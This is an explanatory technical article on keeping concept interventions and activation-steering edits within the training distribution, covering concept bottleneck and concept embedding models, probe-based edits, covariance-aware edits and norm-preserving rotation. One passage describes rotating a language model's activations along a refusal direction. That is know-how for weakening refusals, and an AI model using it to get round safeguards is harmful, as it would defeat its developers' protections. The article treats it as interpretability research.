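# Keeping concept interventions in-distribution with learned embeddings and generative priors

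## Concept interventions and how they leave the training distribution

In a concept intervention, a person corrects a neural network by choosing a property that people can recognise in the input and setting the network's internal value for it to what they believe is right. The rest of the network then recomputes its answer. For example, a doctor might enter a fracture that an X-ray classifier missed. Researchers use similar techniques on language models to change their behaviour or to find out what their internal values represent. However, the edited internal state may be unlike any that occurred in training, in which case there is little reason to trust the output.

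A bird classifier passes a photograph through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a chosen layer produces for one photograph is called an activation, and it is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A concept is a human-understandable property of the input, such as "has white wings", that is usually true or false. Suppose a birdwatcher can see white wings in the photograph, finds that the network failed to detect them, and wants to know which species it would predict if that mistake were corrected.

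### Concept bottleneck models

The easiest network to correct is a concept bottleneck model (CBM), an older design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Its concept predictor g turns the photograph x into one score per concept, ĉ = g(x), and its label predictor f turns those scores into a species, ŷ = f(ĉ). The predicted species depends on the photograph only through the scores, so the birdwatcher can correct the prediction by overwriting the score for white wings and running f again.

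Koh and colleagues built such a model on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Their most accurate version misidentified 19.9% of test birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. They also trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. Supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Correcting a concept can help even when the concept does not cause the label. For example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but the two often occur together, so a corrected swelling score can still improve the grade.

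Even in a CBM, though, correcting a concept can give the label predictor an unfamiliar input. Koh and colleagues trained some label predictors on the true concept values and others on the concept predictor's scores. These inputs have different distributions, and the X-ray results reflected that. The label predictor trained on true values did slightly worse than the others without intervention, but better once the experimenters replaced all ten concepts with their true values. In one model whose training put too little weight on the concepts, supplying the true values made the grades slightly less accurate.

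A corrected score can also differ in meaning from the score it replaces. In the usual version of CUB, every photograph of a species carries the same concept labels, which Koh and colleagues set by majority vote. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. They also trained classifiers on the per-photograph annotations alone, and the best reached 37.5% species accuracy, far below the 70% or more commonly reported for CBMs. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap suggests that the scores carry information about the species beyond the concepts they name. In one of their models, the scores for wing, body and tail concepts relied on the bird's head. A label predictor trained on such scores learns to treat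 "white wings" as evidence about the species as a whole, so a birdwatcher who looks at the wing and overwrites the score supplies a number with a different meaning. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether scores reflect the concepts they name, which useful corrections require, but did not test the corrections themselves.

Majority voting also leaves at most 200 different concept vectors, one per species, for training the label predictor. Changing just one of a vector's 112 entries can easily produce a combination that matches none of them.

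### Editing a network that has no concept layer

Most networks have no score for a concept such as white wings that someone could overwrite. They may still encode the concept in their activations, and the standard tool for finding it is a probe, a small model trained to predict the concept from those activations. Linear probes on Koh and colleagues' ordinary bird network got about 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues also pointed out that even an accurate probe would not show how to change one concept alone.

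Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a recipe for making the change in any trained network:

1. Train a probe q on a small set of labelled examples, so that q(z) predicts the concepts from the activation z.
2. For the photograph at hand, find the activation z′ that minimises λ·L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).
3. Pass z′ to the rest of the network and take the new output.

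The vector c′ contains the concept values the user wants, and L is the probe's prediction loss, which is small when the probe predicts c′ from z′. The function d measures distance, which is Euclidean in the main experiments. The positive number λ sets the weight of matching c′ relative to staying close to the original activation. The "rest of the network" has the same role as f in a CBM, and "label predictor" refers to either one.

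On a benchmark of animal photographs, intervening with the true concept values improved the predictions of a network that had never trained on concepts. On chest X-rays, these interventions did not help until Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned the network to respond to them.

However, the objective does not require z′ to be an activation that any photograph produces. The loss L depends on z′ only through the probe's output, and the probe was trained on ordinary activations, so it is extrapolating anywhere else. The distance d measures how far z′ is from the original activation z and does not depend on the activations of other bird photographs.

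A linear probe for one concept computes w·z + b, where w is a vector of weights, and converts the result into a probability. Moving z′ along w changes the loss, while moving it in any perpendicular direction only adds distance from z. The solution is therefore z′ = z + t·w for some number t.

Suppose the activation has two coordinates that are always equal, because the white-winged birds in these photographs also have pale bellies. Dark birds sit at (−1, −1) and white-winged birds at (1, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies every bird correctly, but its edit moves a dark bird toward (1, −1), where there are no birds. A probe that weighs both coordinates equally is just as accurate, and its edit moves the dark bird along the diagonal to where the white-winged birds are. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't show whether an edit will stay in-distribution. Laguna and colleagues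 found that raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 in their synthetic data moved many edited activations outside the mass of the original ones.

### What it means to be in-distribution

An activation is in-distribution when it has appreciable probability under the distribution of activations that ordinary inputs produce. This is a matter of degree, and it should not be reduced to a yes-or-no test of whether some input produces exactly that activation.

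Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied steering, which means changing a language model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs, most simply by adding a fixed "steering vector". Prompts are finite strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the activations they produce are a countable set of points in a continuous space. The paper proves that, for models with smooth internal functions and randomly drawn starting weights, a steered activation almost surely matches none of those points. Even if the vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next. Their concern is safety testing, because a behaviour that steering brings out may be one that no prompt can reproduce exactly. The theorem also shows that requiring an edited activation to be exactly reachable from some prompt is far too strict a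 standard, since it would reject an edit too small to change a single word as well as one that ruins the output.

It is most useful to ask how densely ordinary activations surround the edited activation z′. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a yes-or-no definition of a divergent activation, as one outside the set that natural inputs of its class can produce, but several of its measurements are graded. One estimates the density of ordinary activations around the edited one. Another measures how badly a weighted average of the edited activation's nearest ordinary neighbours reconstructs it.

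Ordinary activations also seem to fill very little of the space available to them. The activation manifold is the thin, possibly curved region they lie near, and "off-manifold" means away from it. For example, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations over all questions with the same answer. A smooth curve through the seven averages forms a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

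The seven weekdays are an unusually tidy case. Proofs that a manifold can be recovered from samples assume independent samples, little noise around the manifold and a known limit on how sharply it bends. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) calls these assumptions unverified and probably false for language model activations. The manifold is best treated as an approximation that fits some concepts better than others.

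### How a valid-looking edit ends up outside

Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius r in the plane, with positions measured from its centre. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the rim, so both are valid. Researchers copy part of one activation into another to see what that part controls. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% more than the radius. The edited point is therefore outside the disc, even though the class produces each of its coordinates separately.

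This is the worst case for a disc. In general, the edit combines the first coordinate u₁ of one point with the second coordinate v₂ of another, and the result lies outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². For two points drawn uniformly from the disc, that happens a little less than one time in ten. The rate is this low because the disc is filled in. If the valid activations lay only on the rim, as those for the weekdays roughly do, almost every such combination would lie off the rim.

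Grant and colleagues also prove that the only convex regions (those without dents or holes) that no exchange of coordinates between points can leave are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Repeated exchanges can assemble any combination of individually possible values, one coordinate at a time, so the region must contain all such combinations. In a box, the value of one coordinate places no limit on the others. But birds' wing colour, belly colour and beak shape vary together, so changing one concept while holding the others fixed will tend to break the pattern.

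An edit that leaves the training distribution is not always harmful. If the later layers ignore the direction in which the edit strays, that part of the edit does not change the output. But training constrains the label predictor only on the activations that occur during training. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an edit produces the intended answer by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input, so an experimenter who checked only the output would consider the edit a success.

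### Benefit and damage as the edit grows

If off-manifold activations cause the damage, larger edits should cause more of it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Steering Works* with two language models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on three datasets. They multiplied a steering vector by a factor m, added it to the activations at one layer, and varied m. They also scaled trained changes to the models' weights by m.

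For each prompt they had two written answers, one expressing the target concept and one expressing its opposite. Write P₊ and P₋ for the probabilities that the model gives them. Two quantities then track the edit:

- preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋), how strongly the model favours the concept;
- utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)], how much probability remains on the two sensible answers compared with everything else the model could write.

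Preference rose almost linearly with m while m was small, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from 0 in either direction, then also levelled off. Steering vectors and weight changes produced similarly shaped curves.

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues suppose that an activation has a "validity", a number between 0 and 1 for how reliably the later layers can process it, which declines with distance from the manifold. For positive m they write the average validity as

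D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊),

where m₊ is the point at which the line of edits passes closest to the manifold, L₊ sets how far the edit can go before validity drops, and p₊ sets how steeply it drops. Negative m has its own three constants. The two curves are then

preference log-odds = (αm + β)·D(m) + b,
utility log-odds = β′·D(m) + b′.

α measures how well the edit lines up with the concept. While D stays near 1, preference grows by α for each unit of m, and utility hardly changes. As the edit gets larger, D shrinks, which lowers both. If p₊ is greater than one half, D eventually falls faster than αm rises, so an edit that is too large loses the intended gain in preference.

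Xu and colleagues measured only the two sets of curves, which their formulas fit closely, with R² (the share of variation that a formula accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings. The manifold and the decay of validity are assumptions, which they label as such. The premise that an edit toward the concept has almost no direct effect on utility is also an assumption. They use the shape of the curves to infer that activations leave the manifold, and do not measure any activation's distance from it. Each formula has eight or nine adjustable constants, enough to fit many smooth hump-shaped curves, so a high R² is weaker support for the explanation than it looks. The utility measure is also rather strict. A steered model that gave a good answer in other words would score as damaged because probability had moved away from the two recorded answers. In some settings a slight edit raised utility, which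 Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the unedited activation was not quite at the best point.

The weekday experiment is better evidence that geometry is responsible. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one day's average to another's in two ways, either along the fitted loop or straight across its empty middle. The model's answers passed through the days in order along the loop. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some of their tasks unrelated words became more likely than every sensible answer near the midpoint. The size of the edits can't explain this difference, because the edits along the loop did less damage even though they were larger: on a round loop, a point partway along the curve is farther from the start than the point the same fraction of the way along the straight line.

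### Three remedies

The birdwatcher's correction can go wrong because of the edit, because of the label predictor that receives it, or because nothing checks the edit before the predictor receives it. Each problem has its own family of remedies.

One way to keep an intervention in-distribution is to choose a better edit. The user can set a score to a value it ordinarily takes, keep the edit small, or replace a whole learned vector where changing a single number would be too crude. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) describes networks built for this last kind of edit, which represent each concept with a learned vector called a concept embedding. In Laguna and colleagues' objective, choosing a better edit means choosing c′, λ and d more carefully.

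Another remedy keeps the edit unchanged and trains the model on edited inputs. Randomized intervention training, or RandInt, sets randomly chosen concepts to their true values during training, so the label predictor learns to use corrected inputs. Laguna and colleagues fine-tune an already trained network in a similar way. Both methods widen the range of inputs the label predictor can handle, so it matters less whether z′ looks like an ordinary activation.

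The last remedy is to correct the edited activation afterwards with a generative prior, which is a model of the distribution of ordinary activations. The prior supplies the information that the objective lacks, and can be used to assess or correct edited activations. Replacing z′ with a nearby activation that is plausible under the prior is called projection. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, on a language model's activations for this purpose. The idea comes from image editing, where diffusion models can turn an unrealistic picture into a realistic one with the same content. However, projection can undo the intervention. If white wings are rare among birds that otherwise look like this one, the nearest plausible activation may be one that represents the dark wings the birdwatcher set out to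 change.

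## Choosing a plausible value and size for the edit

The easiest way to keep an edit in-distribution is to choose its value and size based on the training data. In a concept bottleneck model, choosing the value is awkward when the label predictor takes logits. A logit ℓ is an unbounded score that the sigmoid converts into a probability, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). A birdwatcher who is certain that the wings are white would want to set the probability to 1, but no finite logit gives exactly 1.

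### Percentile values

Koh and colleagues set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of the values the network gave that concept in training if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. Suppose the 95th percentile for white wings is 4. Using a logit of 20 instead would raise the probability only from 98% to nearly 100%. But because the label predictor in the bird model is a single linear layer, it would change each species' score five times as much, and could outweigh everything else the network detected in the photograph.

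Related concepts were also changed together. When the user specifies a wing colour once, all the wing-colour logits change, so the old "black wings" score does not remain alongside the new "white wings" score.

Koh and colleagues called the percentile rule ad hoc and suspected it was part of the reason interventions helped these models less than a model whose label predictor was trained on true concept values. They therefore trained a version whose label predictor took probabilities as input, so that a user could enter 0 or 1. Interventions worked better, but the error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

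The percentile rule can also move a logit the wrong way. If the network already gives white wings a logit of 6, confirming the concept lowers it to 4. And because the rule treats each concept separately, it can set a value that is ordinary for white wings but very unusual for a bird whose belly logit is strongly negative.

### Two correlated features

A Gaussian distribution is the simplest generative prior that describes how features vary together. Under a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a state z is less plausible the larger its squared Mahalanobis distance, (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ). This measures how far z is from the mean relative to how much the data usually vary in each direction, so a small step counts as large in a direction where the data hardly vary.

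Let two features stand for how pale a bird's wings and belly are. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The network's state is (−1, −1), dark wings and a dark belly, and the user wants the first feature to be 1. For a state (a, b), the squared distance works out as

a² + (b − 0.9a)²/0.19.

The first term grows as the wings become unusual. The second grows as the belly departs from 0.9a, the value that the wings predict.

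The smallest Euclidean edit changes only the wings and gives (1, −1). Its squared distance is 1 + 1.9²/0.19 = 20, and only about one in 22,000 points drawn from this Gaussian lies that far out. A covariance-aware edit uses the formula

z′ = z + Σw(t − w·z)/(w·Σw),

where t is the target and w picks out the feature to change, here (1, 0). Σw is then (1, 0.9), so raising the wings by 2 raises the belly by 1.8. The result is (1, 0.8), with a squared distance of 1.05, exactly what it was before the edit. The belly was 0.1 darker than the wings predicted, and it still is.

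Of all the edits that reach the target, this one has the smallest Mahalanobis length. The most plausible state with pale wings is (1, 0.9), at a squared distance of 1, but moving every bird there would give them all the same belly. If the target is extreme, the edited state is still implausible. With t = 5, the formula moves the belly to 4.4 along with the wings, but the squared distance is still about 25.

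The drawback is that the edit also changes the belly from dark to pale, although the user mentioned only the wings. If the network misjudged the wings because the photograph is underexposed, it has probably misjudged the belly too, and both should change. The belly should stay dark if the bird really has white wings and a dark belly, or if the user wants to know how much the wings alone matter to the prediction. The covariance matrix is the same in all these cases, so the user has to decide whether changing one feature should also change the other.

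### Updating the concepts that nobody corrected

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) builds this kind of update into a CBM. For a photograph x, the network predicts a Gaussian over the concept logits, with mean μ(x) and covariance Σ(x). It then draws sets of logits, turns them into yes-or-no concept values, and averages the label predictions over the draws. Corrected concepts enter the label predictor as 0s and 1s, so the logit chosen for a corrected concept affects the label prediction only through the other concepts.

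Write S for the corrected concepts, R for the rest and η′ for the chosen logits. The remaining logits then have

mean μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹(η′_S − μ_S),
covariance Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR.

For a single corrected concept, the new mean is the covariance-aware edit from the example, except that Σ now describes the network's uncertainty about one photograph rather than variation across birds. If the belly is plainly dark, a well-trained network gives the belly logit little variance, so correcting the wings hardly moves it. This protection is weaker in a simpler variant of the model, which uses one covariance matrix for all photographs.

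Vandenhirtz and colleagues wanted η′ to make the user's value more likely than before, without moving so far that the other concepts' original predictions no longer counted. Their rule picks the logits that make the user's values most probable, subject to two limits. Each logit must move in the direction of the correction, and together they must stay inside a 99% confidence region around the prediction:

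(η′_S − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S) ≤ the 99% point of a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom per corrected concept.

The left-hand side is again a squared Mahalanobis distance. For one concept the limit is 6.63, so its logit moves √6.63 ≈ 2.58 standard deviations. A concept that has a correlation of 0.9 with it moves 2.3 of its own standard deviations.

On CUB, percentile values also worked in this model, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the confidence region made corrections more effective. Higher confidence levels did only slightly better than lower ones. Before any correction, the version with a separate covariance for each photograph classified species with 69.9% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a CBM that predicts species from yes-or-no concepts without modelling how they depend on each other.

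An existing CBM can gain the same ability without full retraining. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) froze a trained CBM, used its concept predictor for the mean, and trained only a small module for the covariance. They tested it on CUB by supplying true concept values one at a time, starting with the concept whose probability was closest to 50%. The results below use one covariance for all photographs. The third column gives the normalised area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all numbers of corrections.

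| Model | Species accuracy before corrections | Average over the correction curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 67.4% | 95.5% | 7,204 s |
| Stochastic CBM, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 96.7% | 8,134 s |
| Post-hoc stochastic CBM | 68.4% | 96.8% | 740 s, after the CBM |
| Post-hoc, trained with interventions | 68.2% | 97.0% | 14,084 s, after the CBM |

The figures average three training runs for the first two models and nine for the post-hoc ones. The curve covers all 112 concepts, so much of the average comes from stages when the user has already supplied dozens of values. In the more realistic case of only a few corrections, the stochastic model trained from scratch did better than the post-hoc model in the third row. The results also come only from CUB, where species-wide labels make the concepts unusually good predictors of one another.

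Hoffmann and colleagues also compared ways of choosing η′, and none was best in every case. In the model trained with interventions, logits for probabilities very close to 0 or 1 gave an average accuracy of about 97%, against 94% for the confidence region and 90% for training percentiles. That model had been trained on near-certain values, so they were in-distribution for it. How typical a value is among ordinary logits therefore does not fully predict how well the model will handle it.

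Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, points out a deeper problem with the confidence region. The user reports only that the wings are white, but the update proceeds as if they had reported a particular logit. For a concept that the network rates at 50%, exact conditioning on a "yes" raises the expected logit by at most 0.8 standard deviations, whereas the confidence region raises it by 2.58. When the network is very uncertain, the standard deviation is large, and the other concepts can move far in the wrong direction. Park blames this for a drop in the stochastic model's accuracy after the first few corrections on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images of everyday objects and animals.

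Park's alternative doesn't require choosing a logit. The network learns a set of typical concept profiles, such as "uniformly black bird", and estimates how likely each profile is for the photograph. After a correction, it multiplies each profile's estimated probability by the probability of the user's values under that profile, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This applies Bayes' rule exactly within the model. On CUB, five corrections raised species accuracy to 96.9%, versus 87.5% for the stochastic CBM and 76.8% for the CBM without concept dependence. CUB probably suits the method because it has at most 200 distinct concept vectors, which are easy to cover with profiles. Averaged over all numbers of corrections, the gains over the stochastic CBM were smaller: from 98.0% to 99.3% on CUB, from 83.0% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.5% to 51.0% on CIFAR-100.

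### How far to move an activation

In a network without a concept layer, the weight λ in Laguna and colleagues' probe objective controls the size of the edit. They saw the shift between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4 in a plot of the activations' first two principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They advise tuning λ if the edited activations need to be plausible.

Tuning λ for accuracy would favor larger values. Laguna and colleagues tried five values from 0.2 to 3.2 on the synthetic data and animal photographs, and larger values made interventions more effective on both. Their main experiments used 0.8, which they chose as an average case without tuning. The label predictor could evidently use activations outside the usual range, at least when the edits carried true concept values. Accuracy after intervention is therefore a poor guide to whether λ is small enough to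 keep the edits in-distribution.

The plot is also a rather lenient test. In the wings and belly example, the first principal component is the diagonal along which both become paler. The implausible state (1, −1) falls at 0 on that axis, the same as the mean. A plot of two components from an activation with hundreds of dimensions can hide many such departures, so the edits at λ = 0.2 were not necessarily plausible, even though the edited activations mostly stayed near the originals in the plot.

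A better distance function would change the direction of the edit as well as its size. If d is the squared Mahalanobis length of the change, an edit with a linear probe moves along Σw instead of w. Σw is the covariance between each coordinate of the activation and the probe's score w·z, so it can be computed without inverting the covariance matrix Σ. For a probe fitted by linear discriminant analysis, which assumes the same covariance with and without the concept, Σw points along the difference between the two average activations. That difference is often used as a steering vector, which suggests that such vectors already have a reasonable direction and that the main risk is their size.

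*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar formula that can have the opposite effect. It chooses the edit that minimises (z′ − z)ᵀM(z′ − z), where M is the average of zzᵀ over ordinary activations. When the mean is zero, M equals Σ, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹. The aim is to change the model's other features as little as possible, so the formula most heavily penalises movement in the directions where ordinary activations are typically largest. Applied to the bird without further constraints, minimising this penalty would darken the belly to −2.8 to offset the paler wings, at a squared Mahalanobis distance of 73. The paper's method rules out such a long step by also keeping the activation's norm fixed.

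### Keeping the norm fixed

The norm of an activation is its length as a vector. In language models it tends to grow from layer to layer, so a steering vector that has little effect in one layer can overwhelm the activation in another. Vu and Nguyen (2025) avoid this problem in *Angular Steering* by rotating activations instead of adding to them. They argue that direction matters more than length because current language models rescale activations to a standard size before each main block of computation.

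Their method rotates within a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is the direction associated with the behaviour, such as refusing a request, and the perpendicular axis b₂ captures how that direction varies between layers. If p is the part of the activation z that lies in the plane, steering to angle θ gives

z′ = z − p + |p|(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂).

The edit leaves the part outside the plane unchanged and preserves the length of the part inside, so by Pythagoras's theorem the norm stays the same. This holds for the formula as Vu and Nguyen print it, though *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that Angular Steering's efficient implementation fails to preserve norms. Comparing norms before and after the edit is an easy way to check any particular implementation.

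A fixed norm is a much weaker constraint than a Gaussian prior. It limits a 1,000-dimensional activation to a 999-dimensional sphere and does not distinguish between the points on it. In the bird example, it would allow the implausible edit from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), because both points have norm √2, but reject the covariance-aware result, (1, 0.8), which has norm 1.28.

In Vu and Nguyen's experiments, edits sometimes failed even when the norm was fixed. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every rotation angle, but two models with 3 billion often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, mixed Chinese refusal phrases into its replies to English prompts. Rotating only the activations that already pointed toward refusal made the output more stable.

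There is also evidence that the norm should sometimes change. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied seven language models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 did almost as well as probes trained on the original activations, while probes given only the norm did little better than chance. This supports Vu and Nguyen's view that direction encodes the concept.

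Aparin and Gaintseva then steered activations to a fixed angle with the concept direction and varied only the norm. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to ordinary text. At the strongest setting, where the cosine of the angle was 0.7, a norm 20% above the original gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Across all experiments, modest increases in the norm cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and changed the steering effect little.

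They suggest that at a fixed norm, a strong concept component leaves less of the activation to represent everything else. The geometry is consistent with this. At a cosine of 0.7, the part of the activation perpendicular to the concept has only 71% of the original norm, and the 20% increase in total norm brings it to 86%. But 20% was the largest increase they tried, so the best norm may be higher. The norm ordinarily varied little in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models, but much more in Gemma.

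## Swapping learned concept embeddings

A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two embedding vectors per concept from each photograph, one for "present" and one for "absent". The user edits a concept by picking one of the two, and doesn't have to decide how far the edit should go, as someone must with percentiles, confidence regions and steering vectors.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Embedding Models* largely to improve accuracy. A plain CBM passes one number per concept to its label predictor, so it does badly when the concepts don't fully determine the label. A vector can also carry other information about the photograph, which improves predictions but stays in the model after a user corrects a concept.

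### Two embeddings for each concept

The model turns a photograph x into a prediction in five steps:

1. A backbone network converts x into a code h, which all the concepts share.
2. For each concept, two single-layer networks convert h into two embeddings, c⁺ = a(W⁺h + b⁺) for "present" and c⁻ = a(W⁻h + b⁻) for "absent". The function a keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones toward zero.
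3. A scoring function reads both embeddings and outputs the probability that the concept is present, p = σ(w·[c⁺, c⁻] + b). All concepts share the same w and b.
4. The model mixes the two embeddings in proportion to that probability: ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.
5. It joins the mixed embeddings of all the concepts end to end and passes them to the label predictor f, which is a single linear layer.

With k concepts and m numbers per embedding, the label predictor receives k·m numbers. The 2022 bird model had 112 concepts and m = 16, so its label predictor received 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in a plain CBM. Embeddings of about 8 to 16 numbers were large enough, and larger ones did not make interventions more effective. Each pass through the training data took less than 10% longer than with a plain CBM.

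All the parts train together on the loss

L = L_task(y, f(ĉ)) + α·L_concept(c, p),

where y is the true species and c holds the true concept values. Both terms are cross-entropies, which are large when the model gives the true answer a low probability. The weight α was 5 for the birds. The concept term ties p to the concept labels. The task term rewards the embeddings for carrying anything that helps identify the species, whether or not it has to do with the concept.

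Suppose the embeddings for white wings in one photograph are c⁺ = (1, 0) and c⁻ = (0, 1), and the network gives p = 0.1. The label predictor then receives 0.1·(1, 0) + 0.9·(0, 1) = (0.1, 0.9). The birdwatcher sees that the wings are white and sets p to 1, so the label predictor receives (1, 0) instead. The embeddings of the other concepts do not change.

The edit equals (1 − p)(c⁺ − c⁻), which is (0.9, −0.9) here. In a plain CBM with a linear label predictor, correcting white wings always shifts the species scores in the same direction, and only the size varies. In a CEM the embeddings come from the photograph, so the direction can vary too (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026, *When Lower Harm Misleads*). The same correction may favour a gull in one photograph and a tern in another.

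### How familiar the swapped vector is

Training prepares the label predictor better for (1, 0) than for an arbitrary edit. The network computed this vector from the photograph, using the same layer that produces the "present" embedding for every other bird. The vector is also an endpoint of the line segment between c⁺ and c⁻, and training includes mixtures near that end whenever the network confidently detects white wings.

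Most of those mixtures, however, come from birds whose white wings the network easily detected. The scoring function computes p from the two embeddings, so a low p means that the embeddings differ from those of a typical white-winged bird. Suppose the score is 2.2 × (first number of c⁺) − 2.2 × (second number of c⁻) − 2.2. For the embeddings above, this gives −2.2, and σ(−2.2) is about 0.1. Another bird has the same c⁻ but c⁺ = (3, 0), so its score is 2.2, its probability is about 0.9, and the label predictor receives (2.7, 0.1). If most white-winged birds have embeddings like this bird's, the label predictor was trained mostly on white-winged birds with a first number of about 2.7. The birdwatcher's correction raises the first bird's number from 0.1 to only 1.

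Training also affects c⁺ only weakly on photographs in which the network overlooks white wings, which are the ones where a user will want c⁺. The task loss reaches c⁺ only through the mixture, which multiplies its gradient by p. When the network gives white wings a probability of 0.1, c⁺ receives a tenth of the training signal it would receive at p = 1. Randomized interventions during training (RandInt) strengthen this signal.

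Even if each swapped embedding is familiar, the combination may be new. In the 2022 bird model, the code h has only 16 numbers and every ordinary mixture depends on h alone, so the ordinary states lie on a surface of at most 16 dimensions in a 1,792-dimensional space. Setting p by hand breaks its dependence on h and generally moves the state off that surface. The distance from the surface is at most the length of the edit, (1 − p)·|c⁺ − c⁻|, so a correction that confirms a confident prediction keeps the state close to it, while one that overturns a confident prediction can move the state much further away.

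A linear label predictor adds up each concept's contribution, but it can still be wrong on new combinations of concepts. Suppose white wings and pale bellies always occur together in training, and together they should add 1 point to a species' score. Contributions of 0.5 for the wings and 0.5 for the bellies fit the training data as well as 1.5 for the wings and −0.5 for the bellies. But if a user corrects only the wings, the score rises by 0.5 points in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

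The 2022 tests corrected related bird attributes together, in 28 groups, as Koh and colleagues had done, which avoided the most obvious contradictions. Grouping does not help with combinations that are possible but rare, such as white wings on a bird with a dark belly.

### Hybrid bottlenecks

A simpler way to give a CBM more capacity is to keep one score per concept and add units that have no concept labels. This is a hybrid bottleneck. The extra units, called the residual or side-channel, form a bypass that carries information beyond the concept labels to the label predictor. When a user corrects a concept, the extra units keep their old values.

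*Concept Embedding Models* gave its hybrid models as many units in total as its CEMs to make the comparison fair. On CUB, each hybrid model had 112 concept scores and 1,680 unsupervised units. Correcting every concept would therefore change only about 6% of the bottleneck, and these corrections had little effect on accuracy in the tests. In a CEM, every unit belongs to a concept, so correcting every concept replaces the whole bottleneck, although the replacements are still computed from the photograph.

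The two designs are hard to tell apart by accuracy alone. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) compared them without interventions on photographs of birds, animals (AwA2) and celebrity faces (CelebA). It also compared bird models trained on a random 25% of the concepts and animal models trained on 10%. MixCEM, the paper's own variant of the CEM, can reduce how much an embedding depends on the photograph. The table gives the percentage of labels each model predicted correctly, averaged over three training runs.

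| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, 25% of concepts | Animals, all concepts | Animals, 10% of concepts | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 25.4 |
| Plain CBM | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 | 24.2 |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7 | 72.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 35.4 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 34.9 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 35.6 |

Removing three quarters of the bird concepts lowered the plain CBM's accuracy by 14.5 percentage points and the CEM's by about 2. The hybrid model was just as robust as the CEM, and on faces it was slightly more accurate. It also detected bird concepts better, reaching 94.5 against the CEM's 89.6 on a scale where 100 means that the scores perfectly separate photographs with a concept from those without it. A model can therefore predict both the concepts and the label well and still respond poorly to corrections,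 because its label predictor can rely mostly on the other units.

Correcting a concept in a hybrid model can even make its predictions worse. Suppose a network tends to miss white wings in backlit photographs, and one of its unsupervised units detects backlighting. The label predictor can learn to make up for the missing evidence whenever that unit is active. If a birdwatcher then corrects the wing score, the unit stays active and the white wings count twice. A CEM could learn to compensate in a similar way, since the embeddings of other concepts can also carry information about the lighting.

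In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured such damage in hybrid bird models. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts. In models not trained for interventions, supplying the true values of all 50 concepts raised the average loss slightly, by about 0.02, when it should have lowered it. The damage tended to be greater for concept sets that left more of the species information unexplained.

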